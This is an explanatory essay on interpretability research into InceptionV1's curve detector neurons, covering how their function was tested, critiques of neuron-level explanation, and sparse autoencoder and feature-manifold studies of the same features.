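The researchers split the statement that a neuron detects curves into four claims. Causality means that curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that often appears with them, such as a clock. Generality means that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. Purity means that it has no meaningful second function. The family claim is that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

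In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence. They bear on the four claims roughly as follows:

| Evidence | What the researchers do | Main claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | optimize images to excite the neuron | causality |
| Dataset examples | study photographs from the whole range of activation | purity |
| Synthetic examples | draw curves and vary their properties | generality, causality |
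| Joint tuning | rotate photographs and record all ten neurons | family |
| Implementation | read the incoming weights | causality, purity |
| Use | read the outgoing weights | none of the four directly |
| Handwritten circuit | set the weights by hand and compare the behaviour | that the description of the circuit is right |

"Causality" here refers only to what causes the neuron to fire. A neuron could satisfy all four claims and still have no effect on how the network labels photographs, and most critics ask about that effect.

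Olah and colleagues accept that the evidence doesn't rule out a second kind of stimulus that the detectors respond to, but any such stimulus would have to be rare or produce weak responses. They think the evidence meets the standards of neuroscience. They also credit Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves and on the importance of studying whole families of neurons.

### How one neuron responds to photographs

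Some of the experiments took a lot of manual work, so the researchers did them on a single neuron, 3b:379. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires in 11% of cases. Above zero, its activations follow an exponential distribution, so each equal increase in activation makes a response rarer by about the same factor.

Photographs sampled from the whole range of activations changed gradually in content. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves rotated by about 45 degrees. The most negative values came from curves rotated further than that.

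To check this impression, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He drew a fixed number of images at random from each 100-unit interval of activation and sorted them into four groups. A "curve" had roughly the preferred orientation and crossed most of the image. An "imperfect curve" had at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupted the arc. An "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation, and an "unrelated" image had no curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Hiding the activations kept them from biasing his labels, but he was the only labeller and knew what the neuron was supposed to detect.

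### Why most weak firing isn't to curves

The clean separation doesn't show how rare strong responses are. When the researchers weighted each interval by how often it occurs in ImageNet, the strong responses were no longer visible on the chart. The neuron is silent most of the time, and when it fires, it usually fires weakly, often in response to images that Cammarata hadn't labelled as curves.

The researchers measured each interval by its contribution to the expected value, which multiplies every activation by its probability, and argued that frequency was the wrong measure. By expected value, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the neuron's activation. In a hypothetical case where the positive activations have an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, activations above 200 make up about 14% of them but contribute about 41% of the expected value.

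| Activation | Share of firing positions | Share of total activation | Labelled as curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 63% | 26% | 10% |
| 100–200 | 23% | 33% | 40% |
| 200–300 | 9% | 21% | 80% |
| over 300 | 5% | 20% | 100% |

Curves account for just over a quarter of the positions where this neuron fires, but for a little over half of its total activation.

Expected value is a sensible measure because the next layer multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, so an activation of 400 has as much effect on a later neuron's sum as eight activations of 50. Expected value may understate the importance of curves. As the researchers pointed out, the max pooling after mixed3b passes on only the largest value in each window. A later neuron's bias can also cancel steady weak activity. If squared activation were the measure, curves would supply nearly three quarters of the total in the example.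 But weak activations at many positions can add up in a later neuron.

The 55% therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose to count. A more direct test would be to set every activation of 3b:379 below 100 to zero, measure how much the later neurons change, and then do the same for the activations above 100.

The remaining 45% may contain labelling errors, as the researchers suggested, or noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Labelling errors also make it hard to tell how many curves the neuron misses. Out of 100,000 positions, the neuron doesn't respond to about 89,000. If the labeller wrongly saw a curve in 1% of those, the 890 apparent misses could easily outnumber the strong responses to real curves. For this reason the researchers didn't publish a precision-recall curve, the usual chart of false alarms against misses.

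### Finding the part of the image that matters

Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most contain clocks. To find out whether the clock or its curved rim is responsible, the researchers calculated how much each mixed3a neuron contributed at each position. Before the ReLU, the value of 3b:379 is approximately

z = b + Σ_c Σ_(u,v) W_c(u, v) · a_c(u, v)

where a_c(u, v) is the activation of mixed3a neuron c at position (u, v), W_c(u, v) is its weight and b is the bias. The attribution to each input is the corresponding product, W_c(u, v) · a_c(u, v).

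Suppose a small curve detector has an activation of 50 and a weight of 2, a line detector has 80 and 0.5, and a detector for the opposite curve has 30 and −3. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives attributions of 100, 40 and −90. With a bias of −30, the total is 20, so the neuron fires weakly. It fires mainly because of the small curve, and the opposite curve does the most to weaken its response.

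The researchers turned these numbers into pictures by optimizing an image to excite the mixed3a neurons in proportion to the absolute values of their attributions. The pictures therefore show what inhibited the neuron as well as what excited it. The calculation is approximate because it ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck between the two layers.

In many images that Cammarata hadn't labelled as curves, the attribution pictures revealed faint curves. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell subtle curves from illusions. The researchers concluded that in these cases 3b:379 detects curves better than a person does.

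The pictures don't fully support that conclusion. They are feature visualizations of mixed3a neurons, many of which prefer curves and lines, so they would contain curves even if noise had activated those neurons. They are good evidence of which inputs excited 3b:379, but weaker evidence that the photograph contained a curve. To check for curves, several people who hadn't worked on the project could label the disputed images after a rest, with unrelated images mixed in.

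### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test whether the curve detectors form a family, the researchers took photographs that excited one detector, rotated them and recorded all ten neurons. Each neuron's response was bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next began. This shows that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same feature, but not that the feature is a curve, since ten detectors for rotated clock hands could produce similar responses.

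A curve in a photograph is usually part of an object, such as a clock, and the rest of the object could be what excites the neurons. The researchers therefore also tested drawn curves, varying orientation and curvature together and plotting the responses as a heat map. The best drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs, so a plain curve is enough to excite them strongly. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference.

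The neurons also respond to curves with a wide range of radii. Tighter curves excite them over a wider range of orientations because a tighter arc of the same length contains more directions, so some part of it is more likely to match the neuron's preferred orientation. An arc of length s and radius r turns through s/r radians, so a 60-pixel arc turns through 29 degrees if its radius is 120 pixels and 115 degrees if its radius is 30.

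Curve detectors respond partly to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. To test whether they respond to any shape with an edge at the right orientation, the researchers drew angles made of two straight arms. An angle excited a curve detector when either arm was tangent to the detector's preferred curve, and it had the most effect when the whole angle resembled that curve. The strongest response grew each time the researchers rounded the corner further. The neurons therefore respond most strongly to curves, but they add up partial matches and don't require a complete one.

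### How the layers build a curve detector

Complex Gabors in conv2d1 contribute to the lines and tiny curves of conv2d2. These lead to larger curves in mixed3a, which combine with lines to form the curve detectors of mixed3b. *Zoom In* illustrates the last step with the 5×5 grid of weights from an early curve detector to a later one at the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. At each point along its preferred curve, the later neuron is excited by a smaller curve that touches the larger one there, which Olah and colleagues call a tangent curve.

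Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. When two detectors have similar but not identical orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the detectors match better. In their article on symmetry, Olah and colleagues show this pattern for four detectors they chose for their clean weights and even spacing, so other detectors may show it less clearly.

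Curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which the researchers call an echo. Those in mixed3b don't, and the negative weights can explain why. Suppose an early detector outputs 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 for the opposite one, and a second detector does the reverse. A later neuron that weights the first detector by +1 and the second by −1 gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the first detector's preferred curve and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for the opposite one, and the ReLU sets the negative value to zero. If a straight edge activates both early detectors at 0.5, their contributions cancel.

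A researcher could test this explanation by setting the negative weights from opposite curves to zero, which should make 3b:379 develop an echo. If it didn't, something else would have to be removing the echo, perhaps the many smaller weights whose purpose Olah and colleagues say they don't understand.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a transformer that also combines lines into curves, so this method isn't unique to convolutional networks.

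### Circles, evolutes and spirals

Mixed4a combines the curve detectors of mixed3b into a large circle detector, in the same way as mixed3a does for small circles. It also has a detector for evolutes, the researchers' term for groups of curves that bend away from the centre, like the concave sides of a four-pointed star. An evolute detector places curves on the opposite sides from a circle detector, with left-bulging curves on the right. A smaller evolute detector in mixed3b is built the same way from the curves of mixed3a.

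Olah and colleagues also list spirals and three-dimensional curvature among the uses of curve detectors. Unlike a circle, a spiral gets farther from its centre as it turns, so its detector would need the inputs for successive arcs at increasing distances. The article on symmetry illustrates the weights only for circles and evolutes.

Mixed4a also has curve detectors, but they seem to detect particular things in the world. In tests with drawn curves, 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with unexplained responses at two other angles. Photographs suggested a simpler explanation, that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Testing with drawings alone would have led to a misleading name for this neuron, which is a good reason to use photographs as well.

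The researchers also used the mixed3b neurons, with attribution, to trace curves in photographs and fit smooth mathematical curves to the outlines of butterflies. They didn't carefully compare the results with those of standard curve-tracing software, which they expected to do better.

### Writing the neurons by hand

If the description of the circuit is correct, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it. In the 2020 talk, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The researchers set these weights without copying them from InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handwritten neurons with InceptionV1's own on drawn curves and found that they approximated them across a range of radii and orientations.

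The handwritten circuit is stronger evidence than a diagram of large weights because it would fail to detect curves if it lacked an essential part, while the same omission in a diagram could go unnoticed. The experiment shows that the algorithm the researchers describe is sufficient to detect drawn curves.

The handwritten program's similarity to the original curve detectors doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses exactly the same algorithm, because different weights can produce similar outputs. The test drawings also varied the properties the researchers had in mind when they wrote the program, so they may not reveal differences in other properties. The handwritten version was less robust to colours and textures than the original, so the natural circuit contains something the program leaves out, which some of the small, unexplained weights may supply.

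*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, puts the natural circuit at about 50,000 parameters. According to its brief summary, the researchers inserted the handwritten neurons into the network and mostly recovered the original performance. To judge that result, we'd need to know how much performance the network loses without the curve detectors. If removing them lowered accuracy from 69% to 68%, a replacement that reached 68.5% would preserve 99% of the network's accuracy but only half of what the curve detectors contribute.

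### Fragility, combing and the cost of the work

The heat maps for drawn curves contained thin wisps, where changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see shifted the response by several standard deviations. The researchers called the curve detectors "fragile and non-robust" and found the same problem as early as the Gabor family in conv2d1.

This limits the claim of generality. The neurons respond to many kinds of curve on average, but a particular clear curve may not excite them as expected. The drawings varied only two properties at a time, and small changes in an image's many other properties could also matter. Tests at widely spaced orientations could miss the wisps, because a smooth line drawn through the measurements would hide them.

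Curve detectors also respond to small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers call this combing and offer several explanations without favouring one. One is that real curves often have such lines, as on spoked wheels and clocks with marked rims. Combing could also help to detect fur, or the lines might make the curve stand out more from its surroundings.

The last suggestion is that combing is a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit. A curve detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a texture of parallel lines, so parallel lines should inhibit it, but only up to a limit. If it receives ReLU(1 − p), where p is the strength of the parallel lines, this input falls from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1 and stays at 0 for larger p. A direct connection with a weight of −1 would instead subtract 5 when p is 5. A neuron that detects perpendicular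 lines could provide this capped inhibition if parallel lines inhibit it, but the curve detector would then also respond to perpendicular lines.

Combing also occurs in line detectors, which counts against any explanation that relies only on round objects. It occurs in networks trained on photographs of places too, so ImageNet's many dogs can't be the whole reason. The researchers had no direct evidence for the shortcut, though neither fact rules it out.

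The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family, but it took months. Even at two months per ten neurons, one team would need more than 17 years to study the 1,056 neurons of early vision. The researchers answered this concern by saying that they had understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance, and that a few seconds with the visualizations and photographs usually reveal a family's main function. That is encouraging, but curves are an easy case, with a familiar name and a shape that anyone can draw. The months of work confirmed a plausible first impression, but they don't show how often first impressions are right for the many neurons the researchers studied for only a few minutes.

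### Does the network need its curve detectors?

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and gave the Circuits work as one example. They wrote that finding a neuron that responds to something recognizable encourages people to assume it has a clearly defined role in the network. They considered this weak evidence, since the neuron might not matter to what the network does.

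Their main evidence came from experiments on class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response differs between categories such as dogs and teapots. In a 2018 study by Morcos and others, networks that generalized better didn't have more selective neurons, and removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing less selective ones. Another group confirmed this for single neurons but found a mild benefit from selectivity when it removed many at once. Removing a neuron is an imperfect test because the rest of the network was trained with that neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. Reducing selectivity this way generally did little harm to performance, and it improved some networks.

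These results don't transfer directly to curve detectors. Curves occur in cups, wheels, snakes and dogs' ears, so a perfect curve detector could have low class selectivity. A network may still need neurons for shapes even if it can do without neurons for particular classes. The criticism that explanations rest on untested intuition also applies poorly to curve detectors, because the researchers measured responses to rotated photographs and drawn curves, and some of those measurements could have contradicted their explanation.

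The criticism is much stronger about whether the neurons matter. Leavitt and Morcos used curves in their example of a good hypothesis. If single curve neurons are necessary for the best accuracy, removing one should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and the loss should grow with the neuron's selectivity. If the network relies more on curve information spread across many neurons, removing a direction that combines them should lower accuracy more than removing one neuron. None of the seven kinds of evidence in *Zoom In* is a test of this sort.

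A small drop in performance after removing one curve detector would be hard to interpret, because its neighbours respond to overlapping orientations and might partly compensate. A more informative test would remove all ten together and compare the damage with that from removing ten equally active mixed3b neurons chosen at random.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, further distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A drop in accuracy after removing a neuron shows that the neuron is relevant, but many different roles could produce the same drop. A proposed role leads to a narrower prediction. If a neuron's role is to detect curves bulging to the right, removing it should weaken a circle detector's response to a complete circle, but make little difference when something covers the circle's right side. Hu and colleagues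 agree that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, but note that other researchers have changed networks' behaviour by manipulating interpretable neurons, so whether a selective neuron matters has to be tested case by case.

They also recommend treating it as a hypothesis that the neuron is the right unit of explanation. The curve family gives a reason to do so, because its ten neurons don't cover all orientations evenly. There are two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that detect two curves at once help fill these gaps, as do features that Gorton later found spread across neurons.

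In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, go further and argue that the separate detectors are parts of one continuous feature. They trained a model to describe the network's activity with blocks of directions instead of single directions, so that a block can represent both whether a curve is present and which way it faces. One 16-dimensional block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, and its activity traced a closed loop as the curve turned through a full circle.

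The researchers split that loop into harmonics, patterns that repeat once, twice or more per turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first distinguishes all directions, the second is the same for a curve and that curve rotated 180 degrees, and the third repeats every 120 degrees.

The single block is a neater description than ten neurons with gaps between them. The harmonics are less decisive evidence, because a set of bell-shaped responses also produces several of them when written this way. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that enough harmonics can describe any pattern, though their result clearly differed from a random baseline. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that later layers read the curve's orientation from the loop. To test that, a researcher could move the activity along the loop without changing the image and see whether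 the circle detectors in mixed4a respond as if the curve had turned.

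## Finding features that single neurons hide

The tests on curve detectors started with neurons that have one main meaning, but many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things, and no short description fits them. One example from Olah and colleagues is 4e:55, a neuron well beyond early vision that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its feature visualizations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron isn't detecting a subtle feature that cats and cars share.

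Polysemantic neurons like this one make weights hard to interpret. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron might exist because of cats' faces, car fronts or legs. If two neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them combines 25 possible connections between their features.

### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah and colleagues introduced the idea with an example from the middle of InceptionV1, where the layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so difficulty telling them apart can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues think the mixing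 saves neurons for more important tasks.

A small example shows how this can work. Four neurons can store six features if each feature activates a different pair of neurons. A later neuron can detect the feature stored in neurons 1 and 2 by computing

ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. If both are 1, the output is 1. Any other single feature activates at most one of the two neurons, so the output is 0. Each of the four neurons takes part in three features and would look polysemantic to anyone who studied it alone. The scheme fails when the features stored in pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4) occur together, because neurons 1 and 2 are then both active and the later neuron fires for a feature that isn't there.

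Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur at the same place. Larger layers have much more room for it. A layer of n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

Early vision has polysemantic neurons too, although the researchers could describe most of its neurons. Some mixed3b neurons respond to curves at two very different orientations. Two such curves seldom cross at any given point in an image, so they are good candidates for sharing a neuron. Other polysemantic neurons appear as early as the second layer.

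### Training a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions across several neurons, a researcher has to find the directions without knowing in advance what they represent. Gorton did this for all five layers with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE approximates a layer's activity at one image position as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

Here x is a list of the neurons' activations, b is a constant list of the same length, d_i is the direction of feature i, which is the same for every image, and f_i(x) is the strength of that feature. The SAE calculates the strengths from x with a layer of weights followed by a ReLU, so they are never negative.

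Training adjusts the directions and weights to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction, ‖d_i‖, closes a loophole, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every direction.

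The penalty can make the directions match features instead of neurons. Suppose a certain curve always activates neurons A and B at 1 each. Two directions of length 1, one for each neuron, need strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single direction of length 1 halfway between A and B reconstructs the activity just as well with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single direction, which represents the curve.

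Gorton used these settings:

| Layer | Neurons covered | Expansion factor | Features | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a | 128 (3×3 branch only) | 8 | 1,024 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b | 96 (5×5 branch only) | 8 | 768 | 0.0000035 |

The number of features is the number of neurons multiplied by the expansion factor. Gorton trained each SAE on 5 billion activation vectors, taking ten positions from each ImageNet training image over about 500 passes through the data. Gorton chose positions with probability proportional to the strength of their activity, so that most of the computation would not go to plain backgrounds. This makes it harder for the SAE to learn features that occur mainly at positions with weak activity, such as a very gradual change in brightness.

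### What the features look like

Gorton's SAE split neuron 44, an unsorted neuron in conv2d1, into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. The neuron has the largest weight in feature 196, a brightness gradient detector that is fairly consistent from weak to strong activations. It seemed to have no clear meaning because it contributes to several features that each have a clear meaning.

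In mixed3b, some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded most to orientations between those the detectors respond to most. Gorton tested both kinds with drawn curves, as the Circuits researchers had tested the neurons. No single neuron represents the new orientations, so a study of individual neurons would miss them.

The double curve detector 3b:359 contributes mainly to three features. Two are single curve detectors, one for each of the neuron's orientations, and the third is another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation fell for the double curve feature and rose for the two single curve features.

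How the penalty is calculated may explain this trend. Suppose a left-facing curve activates 3b:359 and another neuron at 1 each. An SAE can represent it with one left-curve feature at a strength of 1.41, or with a double curve feature for 3b:359 and a second feature for the other neuron, each at a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A larger λ favors the first option more strongly. The trend therefore supports the idea that the neuron combines two features, but a larger penalty can also distort an SAE's results, and Gorton tested only three values of λ.

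Gorton describes the work as a very early report. It gives examples that Gorton believes are typical but does not count how many features are easy to interpret. A researcher could estimate this by asking people to describe a mix of randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which are which. The researcher would also have to report how much of each layer's activity the features fail to reconstruct, because a set of clear features can still leave out much of what the layer represents.

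### Features that cross branches

Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay within a single branch of a mixed layer, probably the one with the smallest filter that could detect it, so the SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b covered only one branch each. The neuron families seemed to support this assumption, since all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in its 5×5 branch.

Later SAEs, trained on the whole of mixed3b, showed the assumption was wrong. No feature was entirely in the 5×5 branch; the most concentrated had about 80% of its positive weight there, and some had almost none. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, which fits the earlier finding about neurons, but many other features seemed to be spread across branches. Neurons outside the 5×5 branch can evidently contribute to a curve feature without looking like curve detectors.

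The percentages depend on the measure used. Gorton calculated them from a norm of the positive weights. If this was the L2 norm, a feature with equal weights on all 480 neurons would score about 45% for the 5×5 branch, because the branch has a fifth of the neurons and √0.2 is about 0.45. A score of 50% would then indicate hardly any concentration in the branch, though 80% would still be well above what equal weights would give.

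Gorton notes that the error doesn't invalidate the features from the single-branch SAEs. But those SAEs miss features that depend on several branches, and the directions they found leave out any part that lies in other branches. Anyone who used these directions to trace a circuit into mixed4a would miss some of its connections.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* trained SAEs on whole layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. These SAEs enforce sparsity by keeping the 32 strongest features at each position and setting the rest to zero, rather than by using a penalty. In the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, many features respond to animals facing a certain way or in a certain part of the image. Colour features in mixed4d have much of their weight in the 1×1 branch.

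Some of this evidence for specialization is weak. The paper counts one mixed4c feature as specialized because about 40% of its norm is in the 5×5 branch. That branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, so if the share is a ratio of L2 norms, a feature spread evenly across the layer would have 35% of its norm there. Like Gorton, the paper presents selected examples rather than a full taxonomy.

### Grouping features by symmetry

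An ordinary SAE produces an unordered list of features. The list may include a dozen curve detectors without showing that they are rotated copies of one another. Gorton's group crosscoder, which reproduced many of the 2020 families in mixed3b, adds this information. It adapts the crosscoder, a kind of SAE designed to match features between layers or between networks.

Because the model has to predict the activity for 32 rotated and reflected versions of each image, a feature's direction has 32 blocks of 480 numbers, one block for each version, or 15,360 numbers in total. Successive rotations differ by 22.5 degrees. If one feature detects a curve and another detects the same curve turned by 45 degrees, their blocks should be nearly the same but shifted by two places. Gorton measured the similarity of features i and j as

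S_ij = max over g of cos(d_i, g(d_j))

where g rearranges the blocks in the way that a rotation or reflection would. A high value means that some transformation turns one feature into the other.

Rotated curves remain separate features in this model because it calculates the strengths from the original image alone. The grouping comes afterwards, from comparing the directions. The model also grows in proportion to the number of transformations, so using 360 rotations instead of 16 would take much more computation.

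*Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) avoids this growth with an equivariant SAE. The SAE learns to give every rotated version of an image the same features, and a separate matrix M restores the rotation. If an image produces activity x, applying M to x once should give the activity for the image turned by 90 degrees, and applying it twice should give the activity for 180 degrees. The number of parameters does not depend on the number of rotations.

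They tested this on small networks that compress and reconstruct artificial images of four simple shapes. M explained about 98.7% of the variance in the activity after rotation. A baseline that assumed rotation changed nothing explained only 5% in a convolutional network and 49% in a fully connected one. Activity reconstructed by the equivariant SAE was more useful than activity reconstructed by ordinary SAEs for answering 180 yes-or-no questions about the shapes and their positions. However, the ordinary SAEs generally used sparser features and reconstructed the original activity more accurately.

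Applying this to InceptionV1 would be harder. The equivariant SAE needs fewer features because it converts each image to a standard orientation, which the artificial images have. But an upright photograph contains curves at every angle, so the SAE would still need many curve features.

### Ten detectors or one ring

Gorton's additional curve detectors fall in the gaps between the orientations of the original ten neurons, and there may be others between those. The whole set may therefore be samples from one continuous ring of orientations.

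In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah argued that a feature can have several dimensions and still behave linearly if it adds to other features and if a change in intensity only scales it. A faint curve and a strong one at the same angle would then lie on the same line from the origin, and turning the curve would move the activity around a ring to another line. Each line behaves like an ordinary feature, so Olah thought that any ring could probably also be described as a collection of one-dimensional features. The main reason to prefer the ring is continuity. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), which prompted Olah's note, describes multidimensional features, including a circle for the days of the week. If a network represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence that the days form a continuous feature.

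Fel and colleagues, whose model represents curves at every orientation with one 16-dimensional block, argue that the many separate curve features are a product of the SAE and not a property of the network. Their model has the form

x ≈ Σ_g z_g · D_g

where D_g is a block of directions and z_g is a short list of numbers instead of a single strength. The model keeps only the blocks whose lists have the largest norms. For the curve block, the norm indicates how strongly a curve is present, and the proportions between the numbers indicate its orientation. The numbers can be negative, which an ordinary SAE's ReLU rules out.

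The result shows that one block is enough to describe the curves, but it doesn't rule out separate detectors. A 16-dimensional block could hold ten separate features in independent directions and still be active at every orientation. Both views predict much of the same data, and the method was designed to find multidimensional features.

A fairer comparison is between the lengths of the two descriptions. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, naming all 24 directions individually out of 12,288 takes about 247 bits. The block description may still lose its advantage, because it must also give a number for every direction in each active block. Fel and colleagues counted all these bits for DINOv3, a much newer vision model, and found that blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. The same count for mixed3b would be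 more relevant to the dispute over its curve detectors.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun also use the ring to explain why some curve neurons respond both to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. They propose that these neurons read the ring's second harmonic, which is the same for both orientations. However, these neurons are in conv2d2 and mixed3a. If the block describes mixed3b, they are too early in the network to take input from it, though their own inputs may contain a similar harmonic.

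### What happens as the dictionary grows

The two views seem to imply different results for larger SAEs. If InceptionV1 has a fixed number of curve detectors, an SAE should find them all and use any additional features for something else. If curves form a ring, a larger SAE could keep dividing it into narrower slices. For evenly spaced directions on a flat ring, the cosine similarity between neighbours is 0.81 with ten directions and 0.99 with 40.

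*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) tests this on a simple case by training SAEs on points from a circle. Larger SAEs did divide the circle more finely, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of features. This happens because adding directions lowers the penalty on total feature strength. On a circle of radius 1, a point midway between two neighboring directions needs a total strength of 1.41 with four evenly spaced directions, 1.08 with eight, and 1.01 with 24.

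Such slicing could use up the features that an SAE needs for rarer things. Michaud and colleagues modelled this with two rates: α for how quickly features become rarer, and β for how quickly the loss falls as an SAE spends more features on one continuous shape. If β is larger than α, the number of different things an SAE discovers grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller, that number grows only as

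N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, doubling the size of the SAE would increase the number of different things it finds by only 62%. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million different things.

However, SAEs don't always keep slicing a continuous ring into more features. When Michaud and colleagues varied the intensity of the points as well as their position, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A likely reason is that an SAE uses a threshold to restrict a feature to a narrow slice, and the width of that slice changes with intensity. If a feature fires when its input exceeds 0.9, it responds within 26 degrees of its preferred angle at an intensity of 1, within 63 degrees at an intensity of 2, and not at all at an intensity of 0.5.

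Real curves vary in contrast, so this case is probably closer to InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues' first three harmonics each need two dimensions, so a ring made of them would span six. At two features per dimension, an SAE would stop at about 12 curve features, close to the number of curve neurons. A ring would therefore still be possible even if the number of curve features levelled off. The estimate is rough because Michaud and colleagues didn't test a ring that winds through extra dimensions like this and were unsure how an SAE would treat it.

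In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a continuous shape. In compact capture, a small group of features acts as axes for the whole shape. In shattering, different features cover different parts of it. In dilution, many features cover overlapping parts, and no small group accounts for the whole. They produced all three with artificial shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals by changing how many features could be active at once.

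Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* found dilution in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. For example, one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Each label is correct, but neither reveals the temperature scale that connects them. Gorton's curve features look similar, since each covers a limited range of orientations. However, separate curve detectors would also have limited ranges, so the resemblance doesn't show whether the curve features are diluted too.

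The most direct evidence from a larger SAE on InceptionV1 is also ambiguous. Michaud and colleagues trained one with 7,680 features on the whole of mixed3b, and a meaningful fraction of the features pointed in nearly the same direction as their nearest neighbour. Slicing a ring would produce this pattern, but they warn that the SAE may instead have learned some features twice, which its penalty does little to prevent. Testing the features on drawn curves could distinguish the two explanations, because duplicates would respond most to the same orientation and slices of a ring to slightly different ones.

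Training SAEs from different random starting weights could provide a second test. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a continuous shape can be divided in many equally good ways, so each SAE may divide it differently. SAEs of the same size should learn the same preferred orientations if InceptionV1 has separate curve detectors, but different ones if it has an even ring. An uneven ring could still produce the same orientations each time, so shifting orientations would support a ring more strongly than stable ones would count against it.

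## Whether other networks and brains have the same features

Separately trained autoencoders may not find the same curve features, even in one network. Olah and colleagues suspected that separately trained networks with different architectures and training images do learn curve detectors, and that the same holds for other features. Their universality claim could mean that neurons in different networks have similar activity, that they detect the same feature, or that the same circuit produces the feature, and each of these needs different evidence.

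Similar activity is the easiest to check. A researcher shows both networks the same photographs and looks for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Earlier studies had found such pairs, but Olah and colleagues pointed out that two neurons can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur and a dog's body. Suppose 100 of 1,000 image patches contain fur, 90 of those 100 also show a dog, and none of the other 900 do. If one neuron outputs 1 for fur and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for dogs, their correlation is 0.94.

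To show that both neurons detect the same feature, a researcher has to test cases that distinguish the two explanations, such as a fur coat. For curve detectors, the researcher would give both networks the same drawn curves and rotated photographs. Showing that the circuits match takes more work, because the researcher has to find matching features in several successive layers of each network and compare the weights between them.

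Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal because they had done little systematic comparison. They left open whether the low-level features they had found in several networks were typical or exceptional.

### Other convolutional networks

Olah and colleagues illustrated curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported finding a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch, and in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The side-by-side pictures are feature visualizations, so they identify candidate detectors but don't confirm them.

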